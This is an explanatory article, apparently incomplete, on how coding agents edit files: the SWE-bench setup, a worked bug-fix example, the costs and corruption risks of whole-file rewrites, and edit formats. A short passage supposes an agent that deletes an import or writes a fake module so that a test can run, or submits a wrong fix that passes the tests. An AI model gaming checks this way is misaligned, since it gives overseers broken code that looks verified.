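# What software-engineering agents need: editing files, running shells and tests, and why regenerating whole files is a weakness

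## The job of a software-engineering agent and the abilities it requires

A software-engineering agent is a language model that uses tools to work on existing code, as human programmers do. It searches the code, changes it, runs commands and looks at the results, and it continues until the change is finished. Claude Code, Codex and Devin are well-known examples.

The code is kept in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of changes to them, which a version-control program (nearly always Git) records. Somebody who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue, a ticket written in ordinary language. Whoever takes up the issue writes a patch, which lists the lines to remove from the files and the lines to add. On GitHub, a large host of repositories, a patch usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can discuss and merge. Most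 repositories also contain tests, short programs that run parts of the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent is given a repository and an issue and has to produce a patch, which is then checked by running the tests.

A software-engineering agent usually has to make a small change in a large repository. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such issues along with the fixes people had made. The average issue was 195 words long, and the average repository had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The average human fix changed 33 lines in fewer than two files.

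### The loop of model, tool call and result

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, measured in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a line of code takes roughly ten. The model cannot open a file itself, so it relies on the harness, the software around it that supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the model's requests and keeps a record of the run. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define this type of agent as a model and a harness.

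A run begins when the harness sends the model a text containing general instructions, the issue and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "replace this text in this file". The harness checks the request, carries it out on the machine that holds the repository, and adds the result, such as command output or an error message, to the end of the text. It then sends the whole text back to the model for its next request. The run ends when the model replies without a tool call or the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

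A tool call is therefore only a proposal. Guo and colleagues point out that the harness has to validate it and can reject or repair it. This leaves room for a good deal of engineering between the text the model wrote and the change made to the file.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it the earlier text each time, and that text grows with every step. It must fit in the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's own coding harness, explains that the window covers both input and output and that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. A harness that adds too much text at each step will fill the window before the work is done.

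An agent differs from a single request to a model in that it gets feedback after each action. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built this kind of feedback loop in *SWE-agent*, when the best earlier results on SWE-bench came from models that wrote a patch but could not act on the repository.

### How SWE-bench turns a pull request into a task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from work that people have already finished. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. The last condition matters most, because a test added with a bug fix can be used to check anyone else's fix. The researchers then split each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which contains everything else and serves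 as the human solution.

For each candidate, the researchers then restored the repository to its state just before the pull request, applied the test patch and ran the tests. Next, they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether a patch has fixed the problem. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that the patch preserves behaviour it should not change. The researchers discarded candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install or run.

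The agent receives the repository in its old state and the text of the issue, but not the gold patch or the tests from the pull request. When it finishes, the evaluation program applies its patch to a clean copy of the old repository and runs both sets of tests. The patch does not have to resemble the human one, but every test must pass for the task to count towards the resolve rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves.

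OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task that works well. In SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue gave that input, and the fail-to-pass test checks that it now produces the right expression. Other tasks were much less fair. In one, the test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the contributors had chosen while discussing the pull request but the issue never mentioned.

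OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. It threw out any task in which any of the three found a serious flaw, and picked 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. These tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need under an hour for about nine in ten of them, and that the quickest group of fixes changed five lines on average.

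By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, resolving 97.0% of the issues with a shell (the program that runs typed commands) as its only tool. However, the issues and their fixes are public, so a model can be trained on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

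Terminal-Bench tests varied work at the command line, some of it not programming at all, and a separate program checks the files the agent leaves behind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tests the same job as SWE-bench on larger changes, which average 107 lines across four files. However, OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

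### An example: the bug on line 812

In an invented example, an online shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more. The discount is calculated in `pricing.py`, a Python file of 1,200 lines, or about 12,000 tokens. Line 812 compares the order total with the threshold using `>` (greater than) instead of `>=` (greater than or equal to), so an order of exactly €100 gets no discount. A customer complains, and an employee writes an issue titled "No discount on orders of exactly €100" and adds a test for a €100 order to the project's test file, `test_pricing.py`. Because some of the shop's discounts are seasonal, that file uses `freezegun`, a package that sets an artificial date while a test runs. `freezegun` is not installed on the agent's machine.

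The issue names no file, so the agent's first tool call searches for the word "discount" with `grep`, a standard search command, and returns the matching lines with their file names and line numbers. One match is line 813 of `pricing.py`. The second call prints lines 791 to 830 of that file, and the `>` on line 812 looks wrong.

The third call runs the test file. Python stops at once with the message `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'freezegun'`, and not one test has run. The fourth call installs the package, and the fifth runs the tests again. This time the employee's test fails in an informative way: it expected 90.00 and got 100.00. The agent has now seen the bug happen. Its sixth call replaces `>` with `>=` on line 812. The seventh runs the test file once more, and everything passes. The eighth runs the rest of the project's tests, in case other code relied on the old behaviour.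 The ninth asks Git for the difference between the old and the new state of the repository, and that difference is the patch:

```
--- a/pricing.py
+++ b/pricing.py
@@ -809,7 +809,7 @@
     total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
     total = total - seasonal_discount(order, today())
 
-    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
+    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
         total = total * (1 - BULK_DISCOUNT)
 
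     return round(total, 2)
```

The line with a minus is removed and the line with a plus replaces it. The unchanged lines around them and the numbers between the @ signs (seven lines, starting at line 809) show where the change belongs. `freezegun` does not appear in the diff because installing it changed the machine, not the repository. The task would have been harder in one respect on SWE-bench, because the agent would not have seen the employee's test and would have had to write its own.

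### Five abilities

The nine calls drew on five abilities: finding and reading code, changing a file in place, running commands, installing dependencies, and running tests. A harness doesn't need a separate tool for each. *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent, which has special interfaces for searching, viewing, editing and testing, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. An agent that lacks one of the abilities entirely runs into problems at a predictable point.

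The model has to search and read files to find the bug, because the issue describes orders and discounts but does not mention `pricing.py`. It could write a sensible discount function from scratch, but a patch for a file it has not seen would contain invented surrounding lines, and the program that applies patches could not place it. Sending the whole repository instead is impractical because, at ten tokens a line, the average SWE-bench repository comes to about 4.4 million tokens. That is far too many for the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested, and wasteful to send to any model on every call. Even the single file is better read in part. If the second call had printed all of `pricing.py`, its 12,000 tokens would have been sent back to the model in each of the seven later calls, adding 84,000 input tokens in all. The forty lines around the bug add about 2,800 over the same calls.

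An agent that can read a file but cannot edit it in place has two poor options. It can describe the fix and leave a person to make it, or it can rewrite all of `pricing.py`, which takes 12,000 tokens of output to add one character and risks accidentally changing any of the 1,199 lines that were fine.

The ability to run commands matters most for questions that nobody foresaw. A harness could provide search and editing as special tools and omit the shell, but those tools can't show whether an order made up of many small items adds up to exactly 100 or whether floating-point rounding leaves the total slightly below, in which case `>=` would not help either. A programmer would check with one line of Python, but an agent that can't run it has to guess from the code, and the guess goes into the patch unchecked.

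The missing package is a minor obstacle, but the test can't run until it is installed. The error message is no evidence about the discount. An agent that cannot install `freezegun` may skip the test and submit its patch untested. It may also mistake the error for the bug and delete the line that loads `freezegun` or write a fake module in its place, and these edits end up in the patch. Benchmark builders have to watch for the same confusion. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automatic pipeline for producing tasks like those of SWE-bench, uses the term "error2pass" for tests that cannot start before the fix because a package or a function is missing.

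Benchmarks mostly don't require the agent to get a project running. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues had engineers prepare each environment by hand until the code and its tests ran. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues worked out the Python version, packages and installation command for every release of every project. A high resolve rate on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can get an unfamiliar project running.

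Of the five abilities, only running the tests checks the finished change. The fix on line 812 is easy to get right by reading alone, but lowering `BULK_THRESHOLD` from 100 to 99 looks almost as good. The €100 order then gets its discount and the employee's test passes, but an order of €99.50 wrongly gets the discount too. If the shop has an older test for an order just under the threshold, that pass-to-pass test fails and exposes the mistake, but only if the agent runs it. An agent that runs only the new test sees it pass and submits the wrong fix. If the shop has no such older test, the wrong fix gets through even when the agent runs everything, and on a benchmark with the same gap it would count as a solution.

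## Regenerating whole files: what it costs and what it breaks

Once the agent has found the wrong comparison on line 812 of `pricing.py`, it has to correct the file. The simplest way is whole-file regeneration, in which the model writes out all 1,200 lines of the new file and the harness saves them over the old version. The usual alternative is a search/replace edit, in which the model gives the exact old text and the new text to replace it. If all goes well, both methods leave the same `>=` on line 812, but they differ in how much text the model has to write and in what can happen to the other 1,199 lines.

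### From reading the file to overwriting it

To rewrite a file, the model first has to read all of it, not just the forty lines around the bug. It then issues a tool call containing the file's path and its full new contents. It generates those contents as it does any text, by predicting one token at a time. Nothing marks which lines to copy and which to change, so to fix line 812 of a 1,200-line file, the model has to reproduce the other 1,199 lines correctly. The harness then replaces the file's contents with the text from the call.

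Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff*, put this formally. They define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code C and the new code C′ and produces a description of the change. Patch takes the old code and the description and has to return the new code:

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

In whole-file regeneration, the description of the edit is the new file, so Diff(C, C′) = C′ and Patch ignores C. The format's main advantage is that an edit always applies, whereas a search/replace edit fails if the text it quotes is missing from the file or occurs twice. But because Patch ignores the old file, it cannot detect that a line has changed by accident.

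### Price and waiting time

Rewriting `pricing.py` takes about 12,000 output tokens. A search/replace edit for the same bug needs little more than this:

```
file: pricing.py
old:      if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
new:      if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
```

That is around 40 tokens. With the wrapping of a real tool call and perhaps a neighbouring line, it stays under 100.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. At those rates, the output for the rewrite costs 48 cents and the output for the short edit costs less than half a cent. On GPT-6.2 Sol, at $10 per million output tokens, they cost 12 cents and a tenth of a cent.

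Regenerating the file also increases input tokens. In the nine-call example, printing the whole file adds 84,000 resent tokens, compared with 2,800 for printing forty lines. Rewriting the file in the sixth call puts a second full copy into the history. That copy is resent three times, which brings the total to 120,000. Printing forty lines and making a short edit instead resends only about 3,100 tokens in total.

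Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which lowers the price of text they have recently processed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for thirty minutes and $0.40 per million each time a later call reuses it. The table includes only the tokens that the choice of format affects.

| | Rewriting the file | Search/replace edit |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 100 |
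| Input tokens resent in later calls | 120,000 | 3,100 |
| Cost on GPT-6.2 Astra, no caching | $1.44 | $0.03 |
| Cost on GPT-6.2 Astra, with caching | $0.76 | $0.01 |
| Writing time at 24 milliseconds a token | 4 min 48 s | 2.4 s |

With caching, output makes up 48 of the 76 cents, and the cache discount doesn't apply to output. The saving on a whole task is smaller than these ratios suggest, since models also write out reasoning before they act. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about the bug, those tokens cost 20 cents however it then edits the file.

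The writing time in the last row is based on *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026), which measured about 24 milliseconds per token for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor. Large commercial models run on different hardware at different speeds. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the rewrite takes two minutes and the short edit one second. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. It would cut the rewrite to 48 seconds at best and raise the price of its output to 96 cents.

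### How much of a rewrite is copying

Liu measured how much of an edited text the model could have copied, using 482 pairs of old and corrected text: 154 edits to short documents such as meeting notes, 164 bug fixes in Python and 164 in JavaScript. Depending on the collection, 74% to 98% of the tokens in the correct output were in lines that also appeared in the input. In `pricing.py`, a much longer file with a one-character fix, the share is above 99.9%.

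Copy-as-Decode, Liu's proposed remedy, still produces the whole new file, but the model doesn't have to generate the unchanged lines. Instead, it writes a short program whose instructions either copy a range of lines from the old file or generate new text. For the discount bug, the program would copy lines 1 to 811, generate line 812 and copy lines 813 to 1,200. At a copy instruction, the software running the model feeds in all the copied tokens in one pass, whereas ordinary generation needs a pass for each token. On two small Qwen models, copying this way was between 6.8 and 303 times as fast as ordinary generation, depending mainly on the number of tokens copied.

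The gain on a whole edit is much smaller, because new text still comes out at the old speed. Let the output have T tokens, of which T_gen are new, and let the k-th copied span have N_k tokens and run s(N_k) times as fast as ordinary generation. Then

speed-up ≤ T / (T_gen + Σ N_k / s(N_k))

If a quarter of the tokens are new, generation can be at most four times faster, even if copying is instantaneous. Liu's ceilings were 29-fold for the short documents, 4.2-fold for JavaScript and 3.4-fold for Python. Liu calculated them from the correct answers, so they assume a model that always picks the right line ranges. When Liu shifted the line numbers at random by at most one, the share of exactly correct results fell from 100% to 15.5%. After training on a few hundred examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 12–17% of unseen Python fixes exactly right, up from none.

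Search/replace edits also caused errors on the same material. Even when the correct edits were written in that format and applied, they reproduced the right text exactly in only 81–94% of cases, because the quoted old text was sometimes ambiguous.

### When a rewrite becomes cheaper

Suppose a change needs k separate search/replace edits. Each costs a tokens for the anchor (the copied text that shows where the edit belongs), n tokens for the new text and o tokens of overhead such as the file name and punctuation. If the new file is L tokens long, editing in place writes fewer tokens as long as

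k × (a + n + o) < L

An edit with 30 tokens of anchor, 30 of new text and 40 of overhead uses 100 tokens, so rewriting `pricing.py` uses as many tokens as 120 such edits. Rewriting a 40-line settings file of 400 tokens uses as many as four edits.

Search/replace edits lose their length advantage when much of the file changes, because they contain both the old text and the new, whereas a rewrite contains only the new. If a change replaces a fraction f of an L-token file with about as much new text, the edits take 2fL tokens, so they become longer than a rewrite once more than half the file changes. Overhead and extra context lines move this threshold somewhat below half. Cheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion and train small models to pick whichever notation is shorter for each edit.

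The overhead also depends on the harness. If each edit is a separate tool call and the model makes one call at a time, every extra edit resends the history. Resending 100,000 tokens of history costs 4 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra even from the cache, as much as 1,000 output tokens. Each edit then costs as much as 1,100 output tokens instead of 100, and the break-even point for `pricing.py` drops from 120 edits to about 11. A harness that allows several edits per call avoids most of this extra cost.

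### How copying errors add up

Price would matter less if the copy were always perfect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model copying text gets one token in a million wrong, and that each token is an independent chance to slip. With an error rate p, the probability that a copy of n tokens contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 12,000 tokens and p = 0.000001, this is 1.2%, or about one flawed rewrite in eighty. If agents rewrite the file twenty times in a month, they copy 240,000 tokens, and the probability that at least one copy was flawed is 21%. Twenty search/replace edits of 100 tokens each involve only 2,000 tokens, for which the same formula gives 0.2%.

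Errors are also easier to miss in a rewrite than in an edit. If the model misquotes the old text, the edit usually fails, and the model reads the error message and tries again. A wrong token in the new text is in the lines that the model and any reviewer are looking at. In a rewrite, the error can be anywhere in the file. A seasonal discount of 0.15 might become 0.10 four hundred lines away from the bug being fixed, and the next rewrite would then copy the wrong number.

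Real errors do not follow this formula, which assumes a constant error rate and independent errors. After a model leaves out one line of a function, it generates the next line from text that lacks the missing one, and it may well leave out the rest too. Errors therefore tend to come in bursts. For the same total number of wrong tokens, fewer copies are flawed, but each flawed copy contains more wrong tokens.

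Models are also far more likely to corrupt some passages than others when they regenerate a file. A model writes what is likely, so the text most at risk is unlikely text, such as a misspelled variable name that other files depend on, or a constant with an unusual value that was chosen for a reason. One commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, described a README file (a project's introductory page) that contained a rude joke. Models repeatedly deleted the joke while making unrelated edits. The error rate was presumably close to one for the joke and close to zero for the rest of the file.

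### DELEGATE-52: twenty edits in a row

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how well models preserve documents over repeated edits. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, music notation, crystallography files and Python code. It has 2,125 editing tasks and 310 starting documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Scoring such edits would normally require someone to write out the right answer for each task. The researchers avoided this by using round trips, in which each task pairs a forward instruction with a backward one that undoes it. For example, the first might ask the model to split a ledger into one file per expense category, and the second to merge the files back in the original order. A perfect model ends up with the original document. The model receives each instruction in a new conversation, along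 with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant documents. In the main experiment it writes the edited documents out in full, so the test is a long series of whole-file regenerations. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document breaks the result into parts, such as ingredients or ledger entries, and scores its agreement with the original from 0 to 100. One run consists of ten round trips, or twenty interactions.

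The researchers tested 19 models, and the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25% of the content on average by the end. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives a range of 19% to 34% for strong models. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 after the first round trip and 71.5 after the tenth. When the researchers extended the run to fifty round trips, it scored 58.7, and its score was still falling, though more slowly.

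The losses came in large bursts, which the formula leaves out. For most of the models, including the three best, round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points caused more than 80% of the damage, and other round trips were close to perfect. By the twentieth interaction, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such drop.

The effect of document length is also evidence against a fixed error rate. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 lost 8.6% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens over twenty interactions, and 40.1% for documents of about 10,000 tokens. A fixed rate per token would make at least one error more likely in the longer document, but it would damage the same share of both. Task variety also mattered, since GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated a single task ten times and 66.9 when it cycled through different tasks, although it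 wrote out documents just as often.

Weaker models mostly dropped content. For GPT-4o, missing content made up around 70% of the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong. Missing content made up only about a quarter of their loss. Wrong entries are harder for a person to spot than missing ones, because the document still has the expected length and shape.

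These results apply to coding agents with two large reservations. First, many of the tasks rearrange a whole document, and the score doesn't separate copying errors from errors of judgement, such as filing a ledger entry under the wrong category, which would end up in the file whatever the edit format. Second, models did much better on Python than on the other domains. It was the only one of the 52 in which most models (17 of 19) left the files practically undamaged, and Microsoft puts the average loss for Python at less than 1%. DELEGATE-52 is therefore weak evidence that rewriting corrupts source code, but better evidence that it corrupts the prose files in a repository, since models did worst on documents that resembled ordinary prose.

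Models have also improved. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 at the end of a run, and GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, scored 71.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

### The dispute over the tools

An agent with tools does not have to write out a whole document, so the researchers also ran four OpenAI models in a simple harness with tools to read, write and delete files, run Python scripts and declare the task finished. Every model did somewhat worse with the tools. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, and GPT-4.1 at 40.4 with tools and 49.5 without.

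Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, objected to this part of the study in a Hacker News thread about it, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The file-writing tool could only replace a file's entire contents, so he called using it "just round-tripping with an extra step". He considers commands that replace or insert a piece of text essential for avoiding risky rewrites. The harness also allowed Python scripts, which can replace a string in a file, and Willison granted that better models might have used them that way. GPT-5.4 split its edits about evenly between running code and writing files directly.

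Other commenters on Hacker News were less sure that better tools would have helped. One, who builds coding agents, doubted that string replacement is still more accurate than a full rewrite with current models. Another had tested both outside an agent and found models good at both. That commenter had often seen older models drop code comments, but had never seen one lose a single character at random, and thought that harnesses use search/replace mainly for speed and cost. A third reported that code comments disappear when Claude Code moves part of a function to another file. These commenters were recalling their experience and gave no data. The third report does point to a limit of in-place editing. To move code, the model still has to write it out again in the new place, and it can make copying errors.

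Microsoft accepted part of the criticism. In its notes, it described the harness as simplified and warned against treating it as representative of production systems, which can limit the damage with checking steps and specialised tools. The notes include no new runs to measure how much these help.

Willison is right that the tool experiment cannot show whether in-place editing protects a document, since no model in it had an in-place edit tool. His objection does not affect the main result, which concerns models that write documents out in full, and he found it unsurprising that this causes damage. To measure an edit tool's effect, someone would have to repeat the same twenty interactions with a search/replace tool and current models. Neither the original study nor Microsoft's notes include such a run.

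### Placeholders, lost changes and noisy diffs

A rewrite can also go wrong when the model abbreviates the file, for example by replacing 800 unchanged lines with a comment such as `# ... rest of the code unchanged ...`. A person would understand the shorthand, but the harness saves the file as written, which deletes those lines.

Developers called this habit lazy coding, and it was a well-known nuisance in 2023. The Aider project, which develops an open-source command-line coding assistant, built a benchmark that year to provoke it. Its *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* describes 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model had to move a long method out of its class and make it a separate function. A check compared the size of the moved function with the original, so a function with a placeholder would fail. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it wrote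 search/replace edits and 61% when it wrote unified diffs, the notation of minus and plus lines that Git prints. It left lazy comments in 12 tasks with the first format and in 4 with the second. Prompts that promised a $2,000 tip or claimed that the user had no hands made the results worse.

People sometimes cite these figures against whole-file regeneration, but Aider's baseline was search/replace and the comparison did not include rewrites. The benchmark shows that a 2023 model was reluctant to write long stretches of code. That reluctance would affect rewrites more than any other format, because they require the most output, but the benchmark did not measure this. Cheng and colleagues still list informal placeholders among the habits of current models in 2026, though one Hacker News commenter described them as a past problem.

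Regenerating a whole file can also undo changes that someone else has made to it. Suppose the agent reads `pricing.py`, and a colleague then corrects a tax rate on line 300 of the same copy. If the agent writes out the whole file from the version it read, it restores the old tax rate. Programmers call this a lost update. A search/replace edit to line 812 would have left line 300 alone, and if the colleague had changed line 812 itself, the edit would have failed with an error. A harness can guard against lost updates by recording the state of a file when the model reads it and refusing to overwrite the file if it has changed since. Git also offers some protection. If the agent and the colleague work on separate copies and merge them later, Git compares the files line by line, so a rewrite that copies the other lines exactly won't undo the colleague's correction.

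For the same reason, a perfect rewrite produces the same one-line patch as a search/replace edit. Reviewing becomes harder only when the model has also tidied the file by changing quotation marks, moving blank lines or sorting imports. Line endings are the extreme case. Some files end each line with two characters, as Windows does, and if the model writes only one, every line counts as changed. The patch for the discount bug would then show 1,200 lines removed and 1,200 added, with the `>=` somewhere in the middle. The reviewer can tell Git to ignore line-ending differences, but only after noticing them. An agent that rewrites a file can catch most of these accidental changes by asking Git for the patch straight afterwards and reading it.

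### When rewriting is the better choice

A model creating a new file has nothing to copy or overwrite, so it writes the whole file. The case for regenerating short files is nearly as clear. Rewriting the 40-line settings file takes 400 output tokens, which cost 1.6 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model doesn't have to quote the old text exactly. At the illustrative error rate, one copy in 2,500 would contain an error.

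Rewriting the whole file is also better when a change affects most of its lines, as when an agent converts a 300-line test file from one testing library to another. With search/replace, the agent would need dozens of edits, and if the twentieth fails, the file is half converted and probably won't run. A rewrite produces one consistent version in a single step and is no longer than the edits would have been. Purely mechanical changes are an exception, because a single shell command can rename a variable throughout a file with less output than either format.

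The remaining case is weak models, for which rewriting the whole file helps when they can hardly ever produce an edit that applies. Even if half of a model's search/replace edits to `pricing.py` failed and it had to try again, it would write about 200 tokens on average instead of 12,000. Aider's *Editing format* describes the whole-file format as the easiest for a model to use, and Aider falls back on it for models that its developers do not know well. Cheng and colleagues also found that small models trained to write full code got more edits right than the same models trained on conventional diffs.

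Regenerating a whole file limits how large the file can be, because the old and new versions must fit into the context window together. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and 28% of the files in Aider's lazy-coding benchmark were too large to fit in it. Stronger models also go back to writing whole files when the harness has no tool for changing part of one.

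## Edit formats: how a model says what to change and where

To fix line 812 without rewriting `pricing.py`, the model has to supply the new line and an anchor that the harness uses to place it. Edit formats differ mainly in the anchor, which can be a line number, a copy of the old text, a tag the harness has attached to the line, or a function name.

Cheng and colleagues' definition, Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′, assumes ideal conditions. Diff compares the old file C with the finished new file C′, but an agent doesn't have C′ yet. The model has to write a description of the change from what it has read, and it can make mistakes. The file may also have changed since the model read it. The harness may then have to apply a slightly wrong description E to a slightly different file D, and the definition does not cover Patch(D, E).

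*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: an edit can succeed, fail cleanly, or fail silently. It fails cleanly when the harness rejects it and sends the model an error message, which takes an extra call or two to recover from. It fails silently when the harness changes the wrong place and reports success, leaving a damaged file that nobody knows about.

### Line numbers

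The shortest anchor is a bare line number:

```
file: pricing.py
replace lines 812-812 with:
    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
```

The harness replaces line 812 with the new text without checking what was there. The model doesn't copy any old text, so it can't miscopy it. But if a colleague adds an import at the top of the file after the agent has read it, the comparison moves down to line 813, and the edit replaces the blank line above it instead. The file then contains both versions of the comparison, one above the other. Python would catch this error at the next run, because an `if` line needs an indented line beneath it. In a list of settings, where each line stands alone, the edit would overwrite a neighbouring setting and the program would run with the wrong value.

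The agent can also cause the shift itself if it adds three lines near the top of a file and then uses line numbers from an older listing. Models also miscount lines. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests that reproduce a reported bug, uses search/replace partly because models often get exact line numbers wrong.

A unified diff combines line numbers with copied text:

```
--- a/pricing.py
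+++ b/pricing.py
@@ -811,3 +811,3 @@
 
-    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
+    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
         total = total * (1 - BULK_DISCOUNT)
```

In the header, the numbers after the minus give the passage's first line and number of lines in the old file, and those after the plus do the same for the new file. If the fix added two lines, the second pair would be 811,5. The model writes this header before it has written the lines it is counting, and Git rejects the patch as corrupt if the counts are wrong.

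A wrong starting line does less harm. GNU patch, the standard program for applying such diffs, compares the unchanged and removed lines with the file at the stated position and searches nearby if they do not match. The diff therefore still applies if an import added at the top has shifted the line numbers. GNU patch can also tolerate a mismatch in the outermost context lines, up to a limit called the fuzz factor. If the same lines occur twice in the file, it can pick the wrong copy when the stated number is closer to that one.

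### Patches without line numbers

OpenAI's models write patches in a notation called V4A, which drops the line numbers and relies on the surrounding text. If the function around line 812 is `order_total`, the fix is:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: pricing.py
@@ def order_total(order):
     total = total - seasonal_discount(order, today())
 
-    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
+    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
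         total = total * (1 - BULK_DISCOUNT)
*** End Patch
```

The text after the @ signs matches a line in the file and limits the search to the part below it. This text is optional, and the sample patch in OpenClaw's *apply_patch tool*, a page from the manual of an open-source agent, leaves it out. The harness then looks for the unchanged and removed lines in the order they appear in the patch. If there is no exact match, Codex tries progressively looser comparisons, according to *The V4A Diff Format* (2026). The model doesn't have to count lines, and edits elsewhere in the file don't matter. The patch fails if the model misquotes a context line, and is ambiguous if the quoted lines occur more than once.

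A single patch can create, change and delete several files. This helps when renaming a function and updating its callers, but if only part of the patch applies, callers may be left using a name that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* lets the harness developer choose between undoing everything and keeping the parts that worked. It calls for the harness to return a failure status with a short explanation, so that the model can reread the file and write a better patch.

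### Search/replace

Harnesses that take search/replace edits as plain text separate the old text from the new with markers like these:

```
pricing.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
=======
    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of maintenance work involving several bugs, has its editing model use this notation. The search text must match the file exactly, including indentation, and must occur only once. If the search text is empty, the edit replaces the whole file.

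Cheng and colleagues point out that if the file itself contains the marker text, the harness cannot tell where the old text ends. Git writes similar markers into files when two people's changes conflict, so a file that documents or tests such conflicts would trigger the problem. A tool call with separate fields for the old and new text avoids it. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes one with fields named `old_str` and `new_str`. Unless the old text occurs exactly once, the harness returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. The same tool has an `insert` command that takes a line number, so, like any line-number edit, it can go wrong when lines shift.

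Suppose that `pricing.py` also has a function `quote_total`, which shows customers a price before they order and makes the same comparison. The edit above now matches twice and fails. The model has to quote more text, including a line that differs between the two functions, perhaps the one with the seasonal discount. The error is useful here because it reveals that the bug exists in two places, whereas an edit by line number would have fixed one and left the other.

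Whitespace is the other common problem. A tab and four spaces can look alike in a listing, and spaces at the end of a line are invisible. Many harnesses therefore fall back on looser matching. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that tries nine comparisons in order until one finds a match. The first is exact. Some of the later ones ignore spaces at line ends, treat any run of whitespace as a single space, ignore indentation or undo escape sequences such as `\n`. Others look only for the first and last lines of the quoted text and accept a roughly similar middle. When several places qualify, one of these comparisons uses a similarity threshold of only 0.3. Many blocks of code start and end with the same lines, so a rule this loose can match the wrong block.

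A harness can also repair predictable mistakes. Claude Code shows files to the model with line numbers, and the model often copies the numbers into its old text. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, the tool strips these numbers and also finds a match when the model has written curly quotation marks where the file has straight ones. It rejects edits to a file that the model has not read. It also compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read before asking the user for permission, and again just before writing because the user may take minutes to respond.

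Search/replace doesn't strictly need that last check, since the quoted text still matches after a change elsewhere in the file. But the new text can depend on code outside the quoted text. If a colleague has since renamed `BULK_THRESHOLD` but overlooked line 812, the edit would match and the new line would use the old name. The model would catch this only if it had to reread the file.

### Tagged lines

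Search/replace makes the model write out text that the harness already has. Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source harness, proposed an alternative in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026). When the model reads a file, each line arrives with its number and a short tag calculated from its content, known as a hash. The edit then refers to the tag (the tags here are invented):

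```
811:c2|
812:b7|    if total > BULK_THRESHOLD:
813:09|        total = total * (1 - BULK_DISCOUNT)

replace 812:b7 with:
    if total >= BULK_THRESHOLD:
```

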